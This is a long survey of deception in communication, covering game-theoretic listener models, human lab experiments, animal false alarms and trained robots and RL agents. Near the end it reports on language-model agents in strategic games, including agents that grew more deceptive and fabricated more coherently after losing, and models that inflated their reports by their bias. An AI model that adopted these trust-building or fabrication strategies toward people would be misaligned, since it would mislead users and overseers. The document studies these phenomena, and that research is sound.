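Suppose β is 0.5 and a literal listener opens the right-hand door once its belief that the tiger is on the left passes 0.9. Its belief starts at 0.5, and it hears three times that the tiger is certainly on the left. Its belief rises to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.94, and it opens the door. The repeated messages add no evidence, but the averaging rule counts each one as new evidence. A Bayesian listener keeps track of the evidence behind the sender's belief, so it doesn't count the same growl twice.

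Gmytrasiewicz suggests that a literal listener could increase β when relying on messages has led to good results. That would let an enemy build trust before exploiting it, much as in Sobel's theory. Once honest messages have raised β to 0.85, a single lie moves the listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.925. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) proposes a more systematic way for these simplest agents to learn from messages. The 2020 paper only sketches deception between agents that do model each other. *Telling Friend from Foe* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2021) also takes a Bayesian approach to that subject.

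Deeper reasoning protects a hearer better, but the computation required grows quickly. An agent that considers M possible models of the other at each of l levels may have to solve about Mˡ planning problems, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. No agent in this framework can model another as more sophisticated than itself, so any hearer remains open to manipulation by a sender that reasons more deeply.

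### A hearer that knows only that something is wrong

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) look for a defence against deception that doesn't require the hearer to reason more deeply. They call the number of levels of reasoning about another agent's reasoning that an agent can handle its depth of mentalising. A deeper reasoner can predict how a shallower one will learn from its behaviour, and can act so as to plant a false belief. Earlier work by Ştefan Sarkadi, one of the paper's authors, and by others had illustrated several ways deeper reasoners exploit shallower ones.

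The shallow agent can't work out what such an opponent is doing, but Alon and colleagues give it an anomaly detector that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent expected. If the mismatch is too great, the agent stops relying on its model of the opponent and switches to a defensive policy that doesn't depend on guessing the opponent's motives. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of an agent that quits a game, apparently against its own immediate interest, because it believes the other player is taking advantage of it.

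They test this design in two repeated games. In the ultimatum game, a sender proposes how to divide some money, and if the receiver rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The other is a zero-sum game in which chance selects one of two payoff tables. Only one player knows which table applies, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves. The mechanism led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by the deeper reasoners.

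In these games, players mislead through their behaviour rather than through false statements. The game with two payoff tables is closer to lying about the environment, because the informed player's moves can mislead the other player about which table applies.

A simplified ultimatum game shows how a receiver can deter a deceiver by giving up some of its own payoff. Suppose a sender divides 10 units with a receiver in each of ten rounds. The receiver tolerates two offers below 5. If it gets a third, it rejects that offer and every later one.

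| Sender's offers | Sender's total | Receiver's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every round, to a receiver that accepts everything | 90 | 10 |
| 1 every round, to a receiver with the alarm | 18 | 2 |
| 1 twice, then 5, to a receiver with the alarm | 58 | 42 |
| 5 every round | 50 | 50 |

If the sender keeps making low offers, the alarm makes the receiver lose 8 of the 10 it would have had by accepting them, but the sender loses 72. A sender that knows about the alarm will therefore not set it off, and the receiver gets 42 instead of 10. This works only if the sender believes that the receiver will carry out a policy that hurts them both.

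The sender still exploits the two low offers that the receiver tolerates. Alon and colleagues concede that an opponent who reasons more deeply can learn to manipulate their defence, though the defence leaves that opponent less freedom.

### What suspicion costs

An alarm can also go off when nobody is lying. Suppose a hearer checks ten reports from a sender whose observations are 60% accurate. An honest sender is wrong 40% of the time, and a liar that always reports the opposite of what it observed is wrong 60% of the time. The hearer stops listening if too many of the ten reports turn out to be wrong:

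| Wrong reports needed to set off the alarm | Honest senders shut out | Liars shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 83% |
| 6 | 17% | 63% |
| 7 | 5% | 38% |
| 8 | 1% | 17% |

In this setting, an alarm that catches most of the liars also shuts out many honest senders. With 85% accurate observations, an alarm set at five wrong reports would shut out nearly all the liars and only about 1% of honest senders. Alon and colleagues suggest that people may have similar detectors, and that an oversensitive one could produce suspicious or conspiratorial thinking without elaborate reasoning about other people's motives.

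A hearer that ignores an honest sender misses useful information. In the two-day example with stakes of 2 and 10, ignoring a friendly scout reduces the hearer's expected total from 12 to 6. The scout also loses, because it wanted the hearer to find the food. Even if there is a 40% chance that the scout is an enemy, refusing to listen lowers the hearer's expected total by 2.

Distrust can do more damage if the hearer treats a message as evidence for its opposite. Suppose an honest sender's observations are 85% accurate, but the hearer thinks the sender is 90% likely to be a foe that reverses every report. If the hearer starts from even odds and the sender reports hearing the tiger on the left, the hearer concludes that there is a 78% chance it is on the right. If the sender heard correctly, its honest report has left the hearer further from the truth than silence would have. By the test in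 Sobel's later work on lying, the report counts as deception, because falsely reporting the tiger on the right would have left the hearer with more accurate beliefs.

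## Laboratory experiments with people

In the equilibrium models, a sender's best message depends on how many hearers are credulous, which can't be derived from theory. Economists have estimated this number in the laboratory. They give one person information that another needs, pay both according to what the second person does, and let the first lie.

### Two options and two messages

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, ran an early and much-copied experiment with 225 pairs of students in Israel. Option A always paid the hearer more and the sender less than option B did, but only the sender knew the payoffs. The sender told the hearer either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse, and the hearer picked an option.

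Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, repeated the game in Germany with 570 people, using the same three sets of payoffs in euros:

| A pays (sender, hearer) | B pays (sender, hearer) | Lied, Gneezy | Lied, Sutter | Hearers who followed the message, Sutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 44% | 67% |
| 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 35% | 75% |
| 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 59% | 74% |

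A sender who cares only about money should ignore the size of these payoffs. If hearers follow the message with probability q, option B results with probability q after a lie and 1 − q after the truth. Lying is therefore better whenever q is above one half, whether B is worth one euro more or ten.

Yet how often people lied depended on the amounts at stake. In Gneezy's data, lying fell by about half when the hearer's loss rose from 1 to 10. With that loss held at 10, lying tripled when the sender's gain rose from 1 to 10. Sutter also found more lying when the sender gained more. Lying fell in his data when the hearer lost more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

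Some of this restraint comes from generosity rather than a dislike of lying. Gneezy had other students choose between the options directly, without sending a message, so they did not have to lie. Of these students, 66%, 42% and 90% took the option that was better for themselves. Each figure is well above the corresponding rate of lying, so many people would take the money but would not lie for it. But if everyone who lied would also have taken the money directly, the rates of lying among people who would take it are 55%, 40% and 58%, which vary much less than the raw rates. In a comment on the article, the economists Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued that the data fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result.

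### What a lie earned

Sutter's figures are enough to work out what each message was worth against the hearers that senders actually met. In the third game, 74% of hearers followed the message, so a lie earned

0.74 × 15 + 0.26 × 5 = 12.40 euros

on average, and the truth earned 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 15 = 7.60. This assumes that hearers were as ready to follow a message recommending A as one recommending B. Sutter also ran the game with 342 people in teams of two or three, each team acting as a single sender or hearer, with the same payoffs per person.

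| Who played | Sender's gain from B | Hearers who followed | A lie earned | The truth earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 (hearer loses 1) | 67% | 5.67 | 5.33 |
| Individuals | 1 (hearer loses 10) | 75% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Individuals | 10 | 74% | 12.40 | 7.60 |
| Teams | 1 (hearer loses 1) | 64% | 5.64 | 5.36 |
| Teams | 1 (hearer loses 10) | 45% | 5.45 | 5.55 |
| Teams | 10 | 67% | 11.70 | 8.30 |

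Lying earned more than telling the truth in every game against individuals. It earned less in only one of the team games, where the 45% figure comes from 22 teams, too few to distinguish it from 50%.

It was reasonable for individual hearers to follow the messages. They knew nothing about the payoffs, and 54% of the messages across the three games were true, so following was slightly better than doing the opposite. In the third game, 59% of senders lied, and a hearer would have earned 10.90 on average by doing the opposite and 9.10 by following, but hearers had no way of knowing which game they were in.

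### Telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved

After the senders had chosen, Sutter asked them which option they expected the hearer to pick. Nearly everyone who lied expected to be believed. But of the individuals who told the truth, 44% in the first two games and 79% in the third expected the hearer to pick the other option. Sutter counts these truth-tellers as deceivers too, which raises his measure of deception from 44% to 67% in the first game, from 35% to 61% in the second, and from 59% to 89% in the third.

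These senders may have had a more innocent motive. They might have told the truth on principle while expecting not to be believed, or wished the hearer well and feared that the message would be misread. Sutter investigated this by filming the teams, whose members had to talk to each other. Teams lied only about a quarter of the time, less often than individuals. But 37 of the 52 truthful teams expected the hearers to choose B, and in 34 of those 37 someone argued that the truth would earn more because the other team wouldn't believe it. Only three told the truth to avoid lying.

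Some teams realized that this reasoning could go on forever, as in the phantom-goal cases, but every team that discussed this ended up telling the truth.

Telling the truth in the hope of being disbelieved mostly failed. Individuals who tried it guessed that about a third of hearers follow messages, but 72% did. In the third game, their expected payoff from telling the truth was 7.60, compared with 12.40 from an ordinary lie. Teams made the same mistake as senders and as hearers. Sender teams expected hearers to follow 44% of the time, but 59% did. Hearer teams distrusted messages even though about three-quarters of them were true. With 10 euros at stake, hearers lost money on average when they refused to follow a message.

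By Sobel's test, a true message deceives a hearer who believes the opposite of what it says, because a false message would have left that hearer closer to the truth. But deceiving someone with the truth in this way depends on there being only two options. Sutter notes that with a third option, the sender may no longer have a reason to try it, since a hearer who merely disbelieves "A is best" has two other options and may not choose the one the sender wants.

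### More information than equilibrium allows

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), the lies can be large or small. The experiment closely follows the scout with a bias. The sender sees a secret number, which is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal chances, and sends the hearer a message of the form "The number I received is 7". The hearer then picks a whole number from 1 to 9. A hearer who picks a when the secret number is s gets

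110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

points, and the sender's payoff is the same with s + d in place of s. The sender thus wants an action that is d too high for the hearer. Both players know d, and after each round they see the true number and what each of them earned.

The main sessions had 92 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles, who swapped roles at random and never had the same partner twice. The predictions below come from the most informative equilibrium. The correlations range from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect increasing linear relation).

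| Bias d | Secret number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Sender's points: predicted, actual | Hearer's points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 106, 99 | 110, 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 90, 89 | 95, 94 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 72, 75 | 87, 84 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 29, 37 | 72, 66 |

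As theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But when the bias was above 0.5, senders revealed more than the equilibrium allows, and hearers relied on their messages more than they would in equilibrium. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

Messages can be informative without being honest. With a bias of 4, senders who saw 1, 3, 5 or 7 passed on the true number only 16% of the time, though some of the false numbers came from a random draw that the game let senders request. More than half of all messages were "9". The messages were still informative because senders who said 9 had seen a higher number on average (6.0) than those who said 1 (2.9).

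Exaggeration influenced the listeners. They responded to the message "5" with an average action of 4.3, and to "9" with 6.6. A sender who had seen 5 and wanted an action of 9 therefore got much closer to it by sending "9" than by telling the truth.

At this bias, senders earned about 7 points more per round than in equilibrium, and hearers earned about 6 fewer. A hearer who ignored every message and always picked 5 would have averaged about 72 points, while hearers averaged 66. The messages contained useful information, but hearers took them too literally to benefit from it. If they had known the senders' habits and answered the five messages, in order from "1" to "9", with 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, they would have averaged about 77.

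The senders' gain is also smaller than it looks. With a bias of 4, senders earned 37 points a round when they were free to lie, but they would have earned 40 if the hearer had known the secret number and acted on it. They would also have earned more this way at each of the other three biases. However, no sender could have obtained that result by becoming honest on their own.

### Which findings recurred

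Cai and Wang found that it made little difference how sharply payoffs fell with a bad choice, or whether the sender's information was sometimes wrong. The second result counts against the idea that hearers simply defer to an expert. In one group that played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, neither side's earnings moved steadily towards the equilibrium.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also observed overcommunication among subjects in Taiwan, who played a five-number game and a simpler three-number game. Their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game.

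Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) surveyed the field. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) concludes from the published version of their survey that senders reveal less as interests diverge, but that there is little or no sign of senders reporting only an interval, as Crawford and Sobel predicted they would. People instead tend to inflate the true number, as language models also do when they play the sender.

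The survey leaves out most of the work on lying that followed Gneezy, so its conclusion doesn't extend to his results. The comparison with Sutter is more useful for assessing them, and it supports the effect of the liar's gain better than the effect of the hearer's loss.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

People may overcommunicate because lying bothers them, or because they don't think far enough ahead about how others will respond. Both explanations could be true, for different people.

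The second explanation sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest hearer believes it. One step up, the sender names the number it wants the hearer to pick, and the hearer subtracts the bias from what it hears. Each type assumes that the others are a step behind. Cai and Wang could fit about three-quarters of their subjects to one of these types. But a rival model, in which people judge each other correctly but choose with some error, also fits the data fairly well, so a good fit is not strong evidence for either model.

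With a bias of 4, a sender who has seen 3 wants an action of 7. This happened 122 times, and the sender said "7" in 25 of them. A hearer who fully believed that message would have picked 7, but the actual hearers responded to "7" with an average action of 4.8 and to "9" with 6.6. So a sender who had no qualms about lying and judged the hearers correctly would have said "9". Saying "7" is consistent with being willing to lie but overestimating the hearer's trust. However, a dislike of big lies could also produce this choice, and Kartik's model includes a penalty for them.

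Hsieh and Wang's simpler game is also evidence for limited reasoning. Using three numbers instead of five makes the game easier to think through, but it should not change how strongly people's consciences affect their choices.

*An experimental study of truth-telling in a sender-receiver game* (Sanchez-Pages and Vorsatz, 2007) provides evidence for a dislike of lying. Hearers could punish a liar at a cost to themselves, which someone who cares only about money would never do in a single encounter. The people who punished liars also told the truth more often than the theory predicted when they were senders, while those who let lies pass played roughly as predicted. So the excess honesty seems to come from one group of people rather than from a slight reluctance in everyone. The punishers may object to unfair treatment in general, not only to lying. But in a later version of the experiment,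 senders could pay to stay silent, and many did. A dislike of lying explains this choice more readily than limited reasoning does.

Asking senders what they expect separates the two explanations most directly. A sender who tells the truth while expecting the hearer to follow the message is giving up money, whereas one who tells the truth because he expects to be disbelieved is trying to make money. Among Sutter's individual senders who expected the hearer to follow, about 43% told the truth in the first game and 52% in the second, but only 14% did in the third, where the lie was worth 10 euros. The reluctance to lie was therefore substantial, but 10 euros was enough to overcome most of it. That reluctance includes generosity towards the hearer as well as a dislike of lying, and measuring it this way relies on senders reporting their expectations accurately, which Sutter didn't pay them to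 do. He suggests that, because so much money was at stake, honest senders in the third game may have told themselves they would be disbelieved.

Both explanations seem to be needed. Scruples explain why some people give up money to tell the truth, and misjudged trust explains many of the odd lies, as well as the truthful messages meant to deceive.

### Small stakes and anonymous strangers

The largest gain from a lie in Sutter's game was 10 euros. In the longest of Cai and Wang's sessions, the extra 7 points that senders earned per round were worth about 15 cents, at 50 points to the dollar. Honesty among senders who expected to be believed fell sharply as the gain rose from 1 euro to 10, so people might not stay honest for 1,000 euros. Honesty might not fall to zero, though, because a larger gain for the liar often comes with a larger loss for the victim, and Gneezy's results suggest that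 such losses deter some people from lying.

Hearers in both experiments had little protection against lies. In Sutter's, they never found out what the other option would have paid, so they couldn't tell whether the sender had lied. In Cai and Wang's, they did find out, but they never met the same sender again. So neither experiment can show how often people tell the truth because they fear losing a hearer's trust, or because they plan to exploit that trust later, as the enemy scout does.

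The experiments also give hearers nothing to go on except the message. Outside the laboratory, people can often ask a second question, look for other evidence or decline to deal at all. The share of such hearers who act on a false message could be well below the two-thirds to three-quarters that Sutter found among individuals. In his game, lying is no better than telling the truth once that share falls to one half.

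## Signals that evolve or are learned: animals, robots and trained agents

Animals that live side by side, and robots and programs trained over many rounds, meet the same senders often enough to learn their habits, unlike the hearers in Cai and Wang's and Sutter's experiments. Neither senders nor hearers have to reason about lying. A misleading signal spreads if its senders eat more, leave more offspring or earn more reward, and the response to it fades if it harms the hearers. How long the signal keeps working depends on how quickly the hearers adapt and on what they would lose by ignoring a signal that is sometimes true.

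### False alarms in the Kalahari

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that follows other animals while they forage. When it sees a predator it gives an alarm call, and the others flee to cover. Sometimes it gives the call when there is no predator but another animal has just found a large piece of food, then takes the food when that animal flees. In *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) watched 64 wild drongos for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts. Stolen food makes up 23% of what these drongos eat, by mass.

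A drongo has 9 to 32 types of alarm call, with an average of 17. Researchers have recorded 51 types in false alarms, and 45 of them are copies of other species' alarms. To test the effect of this variety, Flower and colleagues gave food to pied babblers, a frequent target of the thefts. They then played the babblers recorded calls and timed how long they took to start feeding again. The babblers stopped for longer after a copied alarm than after one of the drongo's own. A copy of a babbler's alarm worked no better than a copy of a starling's.

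In a second test, 22 babblers heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three were the same type, the babblers responded more briefly by the third. When the third was a different type, they responded for as long as before. Wild drongos vary their calls in a way that exploits this. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed the call about three-quarters of the time, and were more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. According to Science News, changing the call made the next attempt more than four times as likely to succeed.

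If each call type works twice before babblers tire of it, a drongo with 17 types can give 34 effective false alarms. At one every 20 minutes, close to the natural rate of alarms, they would last more than 11 hours, and a drongo spends only several hours a day with one target species. By this rough estimate, a drongo may never run out of calls that work, provided that babblers tire of each type separately and that a call regains its effect overnight. Flower and colleagues point out that victims might eventually tire of the whole repertoire, and that a species able to recognise individual drongos could respond according to which drongo is calling instead of which call it gives.

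Babblers also have good reason to put up with many false alarms. Suppose that fleeing loses a babbler one piece of food, and that ignoring a real predator is as bad as losing 50. The babbler should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 2%, so it can tolerate up to 49 false alarms for every true one. In the formula for the share of liars a hearer will tolerate, the babbler has a very low threshold for acting. Drongos' true alarms also let babblers spend less time on watch and more time feeding. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a modelling paper, says babblers must tolerate the false alarms in exchange for better defence against predators.

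If a false alarm fails, the drongo loses only a moment's effort and some of that call's future effect, so its break-even probability is close to zero.

A drongo could do all this without knowing what a babbler believes, by following a rule such as "if a call fails, try another". Flower told National Geographic (2014) that simple mechanisms might explain the birds' complex-looking behaviour.

### Judging the caller and the occasion

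Siberian jays live in territorial groups and give warning calls when they see a perched predator. Intruding neighbours sometimes give the same calls when no predator is present, to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The birds fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A jay that responds this way can ignore the callers most likely to lie and still benefit from warnings by birds that used to cooperate with it.

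Tufted capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms that distract others from food worth competing for. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that the tactic has limited success, because listeners often ignore alarms when such food is present.

Golden snub-nosed monkeys may be easier to fool. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found more deceptive alarms when competition for food was high, which was also when the monkeys responded to alarms most often. The study found too little evidence to conclude that they have a defence against deception. According to the study, the call might also be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case it would not be a false alarm.

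### Robots that compete for food

Researchers who study animals usually see only the current state of a contest that has gone on for many generations. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) ran such a contest from the beginning, simulating colonies of ten robots in a square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points near the food and lost points near the poison. They could also flash a blue light visible to others from a distance. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food might be pushed away from it.

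A small neural network controlled each robot, and a string of artificial genes set the strength of its 30 connections. The genes began as random values, and over 500 generations the successful robots passed on their genes with some mutation and mixing. Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best colonies or the best individuals. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

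When the robots were identical and selection favoured the best colonies, the light became an honest signal. In 12 runs the robots flashed near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they flashed near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Honest signals also evolved when the robots were identical but selected individually, and when they were unrelated but selected by colony.

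When robots were unrelated and selected individually, they flashed mostly when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still tended to approach the light. These colonies scored lower on average than colonies whose lights Floreano and colleagues had disabled to prevent signalling.

This misplaced attraction probably arose in the early generations, when robots flashed at random. Once robots could find the food, they gathered there, so most of the blue light came from that spot and moving towards blue light was a good way to find food. A robot that flashed elsewhere could then draw rivals away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations but did not disappear.

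Relatedness has a similar effect in bacteria. In a selection experiment, *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found that chemical signalling between cells broke down as relatedness fell.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed the unrelated, individually selected robots more closely. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. As robots learned to find the food, this measure rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. The food then became crowded, which put robots that flashed near it at a disadvantage, and robots flashed there less often. From about generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison.

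Yet the light always carried some information. A robot that flashes near the food loses little when few others follow the light, because it attracts few rivals. As the robots' attraction to blue light declined, selection against flashing near the food weakened, and mutation kept reintroducing the behavior. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value, flashing near the food fell by a third. The amount of information the light carried did not fall, because these robots foraged better, so more of them were at the food to flash.

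A robot that turns off its light beside the food is hiding the food's location rather than lying about it. A robot that shines its light far from the food comes closer to giving a false description, since its light looks the same as the light from robots that are feeding.

### One selfish robot in a cooperative team

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to take actions that bring more reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it on teams of simulated robots. The robots moved around a grid and sent each other strings of numbers, whose meaning developed during training. In two of the three tasks, six robots had to cover an area, and a robot earned a reward for entering a cell that no robot had visited. In the third, 16 robots had to reach assigned destinations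 without getting in each other's way.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained each team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one robot with another that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the rest behaved as before. Its training did not reward lying directly. To interpret the messages, they trained a decoder on the cooperative robots' messages to reconstruct what a sender had observed. When they applied the decoder to the selfish robot's messages in the covering tasks, it produced a false map of the cells that robot had visited.

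The table shows the selfish robot's average reward. The last column gives the result of the break-even formula, with the robot that cannot send messages as the silent case.

| Task | Cannot send messages | Others have not adapted | Others have retrained | Share of the time others must stay unadapted for lying to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the whole area | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 18% |
| Covering one half of it | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 21% |
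| Reaching destinations | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 38% |

In the first task, the other robots averaged 58.6 when the selfish one could not send messages and 45.6 when it could. After retraining, their average recovered to 60.8, and the selfish robot earned less than it would have without sending messages. But its early gains were so large that it would still gain overall from sending messages if the others were unadapted about a fifth of the time. The percentages are rough because rewards varied a great deal between episodes, especially in the third task. The retrained robots may have learned other ways to compete besides discounting false messages.

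When Blumenkamp and Prorok separated the robots so that they no longer competed for the same cells, the selfish robot's messages did not affect any robot's reward. They left training both sides at once to later work, so the experiment can't show whether the selfish robot would have found a new lie, as a drongo finds a new call.

A more recent experiment let language-model agents revise their own strategies over successive generations of a competitive task. *Evolving Deception (2026)* reports that Qwen agents permitted to deceive raised their win rate from 0.12 to 0.56 and deceived more as they did so. GPT-5 agents whose instructions didn't mention deception raised theirs from 0.06 to 0.48 and also became more deceptive. After losing, they made their fabrications more coherent instead of becoming honest.

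### A sender that learns to exaggerate

In 2023 the economists Condorelli and Furlan simulated a cheap-talk game in which sender and hearer both learned by reinforcement. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen say that substantial information was transmitted in that simulation. They themselves analyse Crawford and Sobel's game with a sender that learns and a hearer that already reasons well.

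The sender keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state. It mostly sends the message with the highest estimate, but sometimes experiments with another. The hearer knows the sender's current habits and always makes its best response to them, but doesn't try to influence what the sender learns.

In the paper's main example, if the sender and hearer have the same interests, any stable outcome gives them at least 98% of the possible benefit from communication. The sender's experiments are one obstacle to reaching 100%. Because any message might be an experiment, the hearer responds cautiously, and the sender can then learn to exaggerate to offset the caution.

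If the sender wants a higher action than the hearer does, no outcome is stable. Like the biased scout, the sender inflates its reports, the hearer discounts them, and the sender inflates them further. In the simulations, the sender ended up sending the same message for every state above some threshold. Below the threshold, its reports kept shifting, but at any moment they revealed the state almost exactly.

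Both sides earned more than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The hearer in this model knows about each change in the sender's habits as soon as it happens, unlike Cai and Wang's hearers, who took messages too literally. A hearer that learned of the changes late would interpret messages according to the sender's old habits and choose too high an action.

### Paying to check

Besides heeding or ignoring a signal, a hearer may be able to give up some resources to investigate it. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated populations of 100 agents. Each agent could contribute to a common pool, openly refuse, deceive by pretending to contribute, or stay out. The pool tripled, and the participants shared it equally. Agents tended to copy strategies that earned more. The deceivers lied about their own conduct, though Sarkadi and colleagues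 treat the pool as shared knowledge, to which a deceiver adds false information.

When nobody could deceive, agents that both contributed and punished open refusers took over almost completely. When deception became possible, the share of contributors of all kinds fell to about 20%, while open refusers and deceivers together made up 62%. Adding interrogators, which gave up some of their payoff to find and punish deceivers, made little difference when other agents dealt with the open refusers. Contributors recovered to 77% only when the same agents interrogated suspects and punished open refusers one by one, and all agents always copied the better strategy. With weaker imitation, contributors reached 28%.

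A few interrogators achieve little in the model because a deceiver saves a contribution of 1, while each interrogator reduces the deceiver's payoff by only about 0.016 on average. It therefore takes about 62 interrogators among the 100 agents for the risk of exposure alone to cancel the saving. Separate interrogators averaged only 3% to 5% of the population, whereas the ones that did both jobs reached 74%. The effort of pretending to cooperate also lowers a deceiver's payoff, but this effort shrinks as open refusal becomes rarer and disappears when everyone seems to cooperate. If deceivers are skilled enough, they take over the population even against the most successful kind of policing.

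*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014), another population model, likewise found that a better chance of identifying cheats does not always help cooperators. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) argue that cooperation can favour deception. If agents help only those who seem cooperative, a cheat gains by misrepresenting what it has done or intends to do.

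*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) uses a simpler model with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who are honest but give up some payoff to verify what others tell them. At the central setting, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver. A truth-teller ends up 0.25 ahead of an investigator because it doesn't give up payoff to check claims. The population therefore cycles. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers then replace the investigators, who are losing payoff by checking claims that are mostly true.

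Song and colleagues then fixed the behaviour of some agents, to represent AI systems that never change strategy. Fixed truth-tellers increased deception among the rest, because deceivers could keep exploiting them and investigators gained nothing by checking them. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, when 13% of agents were fixed truth-tellers, deceivers rose to 85% of the others. Fixed investigators had the opposite effect, and with 29% of them, truth-tellers rose to 66% of the others.

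If every agent meets every other, the three strategies have equal payoffs when 50% of agents deceive, 30% tell the truth and 20% investigate. Deceiving always earns more than investigating once fixed truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, and telling the truth always earns more than deceiving once fixed investigators exceed 20%. In simulations with these fixed agents, the effects were largest at those two densities. However, the payoffs measure how far an agent gets ahead of its partner, and Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception was stable only among agents that cared about outdoing each other.

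### Why quick hearers can still lose

Adapting quickly helps a hearer only if what it learns about one lie also protects it against the next. Babblers' response to a repeated call shortens within 40 minutes, while the foraging robots were still attracted to a misleading light after 500 generations. Yet drongos continue to live partly on stolen food, because a babbler learns about a single call and the drongo has others. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish robot, by contrast, lost its whole advantage once its teammates had retrained. It had one way of encoding its messages, which differed from its teammates' and did not change to get round their defences.

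It also matters whether hearers can reject false signals and keep true ones. Jays can, because they know who is calling. The foraging robots saw the same blue light whichever robot sent it, so they could only follow blue light less overall. Babblers could in principle ignore all drongo alarms, but they would then miss the true ones, and missing one predator can do more harm than losing many meals to theft.

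## Language models as senders and hearers in controlled tests

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It can play a game as soon as it has read the rules, whereas a drongo or a trained robot learns its signals through repeated trial and error. Researchers can therefore set the model's payoffs in words and give it a fact that the other player lacks, so they know whether its message is true.

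### Senders that add their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the biased scout. Each model saw the state as a number between 0 and 1, its payoff rule, and its bias b, which took five values from 0 to 0.12. It then sent one short message. One version of the instructions told the model to maximise its own payoff, another stressed honesty, and a third did neither. Including later additions, the test used 39,569 model calls.

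Four of the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Llama broke the required message format in 16% of calls, so the averages exclude it.

The hearer was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from each message. The table shows how much information about the state the procedure recovered, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (which of 20 equal bands the state was in), and compares the models with the most informative equilibrium.

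| Bias | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) | Sender's loss, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models reported the state exactly when there was no bias, and typically reported the state plus b when there was a bias b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Whether the instructions stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

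The hearer could easily undo a constant that the sender added, so it ended up close to the true state. This left the sender with a loss of about b², where b is the sender's bias. At a bias of 0.12, the median loss exceeded b² by 0.0019, which corresponds to a typical hearer error of about 0.04.

One account of human play sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take. In it, a sender one step above honesty names the number it wants the hearer to pick. The models did the same, much more consistently than Cai and Wang's subjects.

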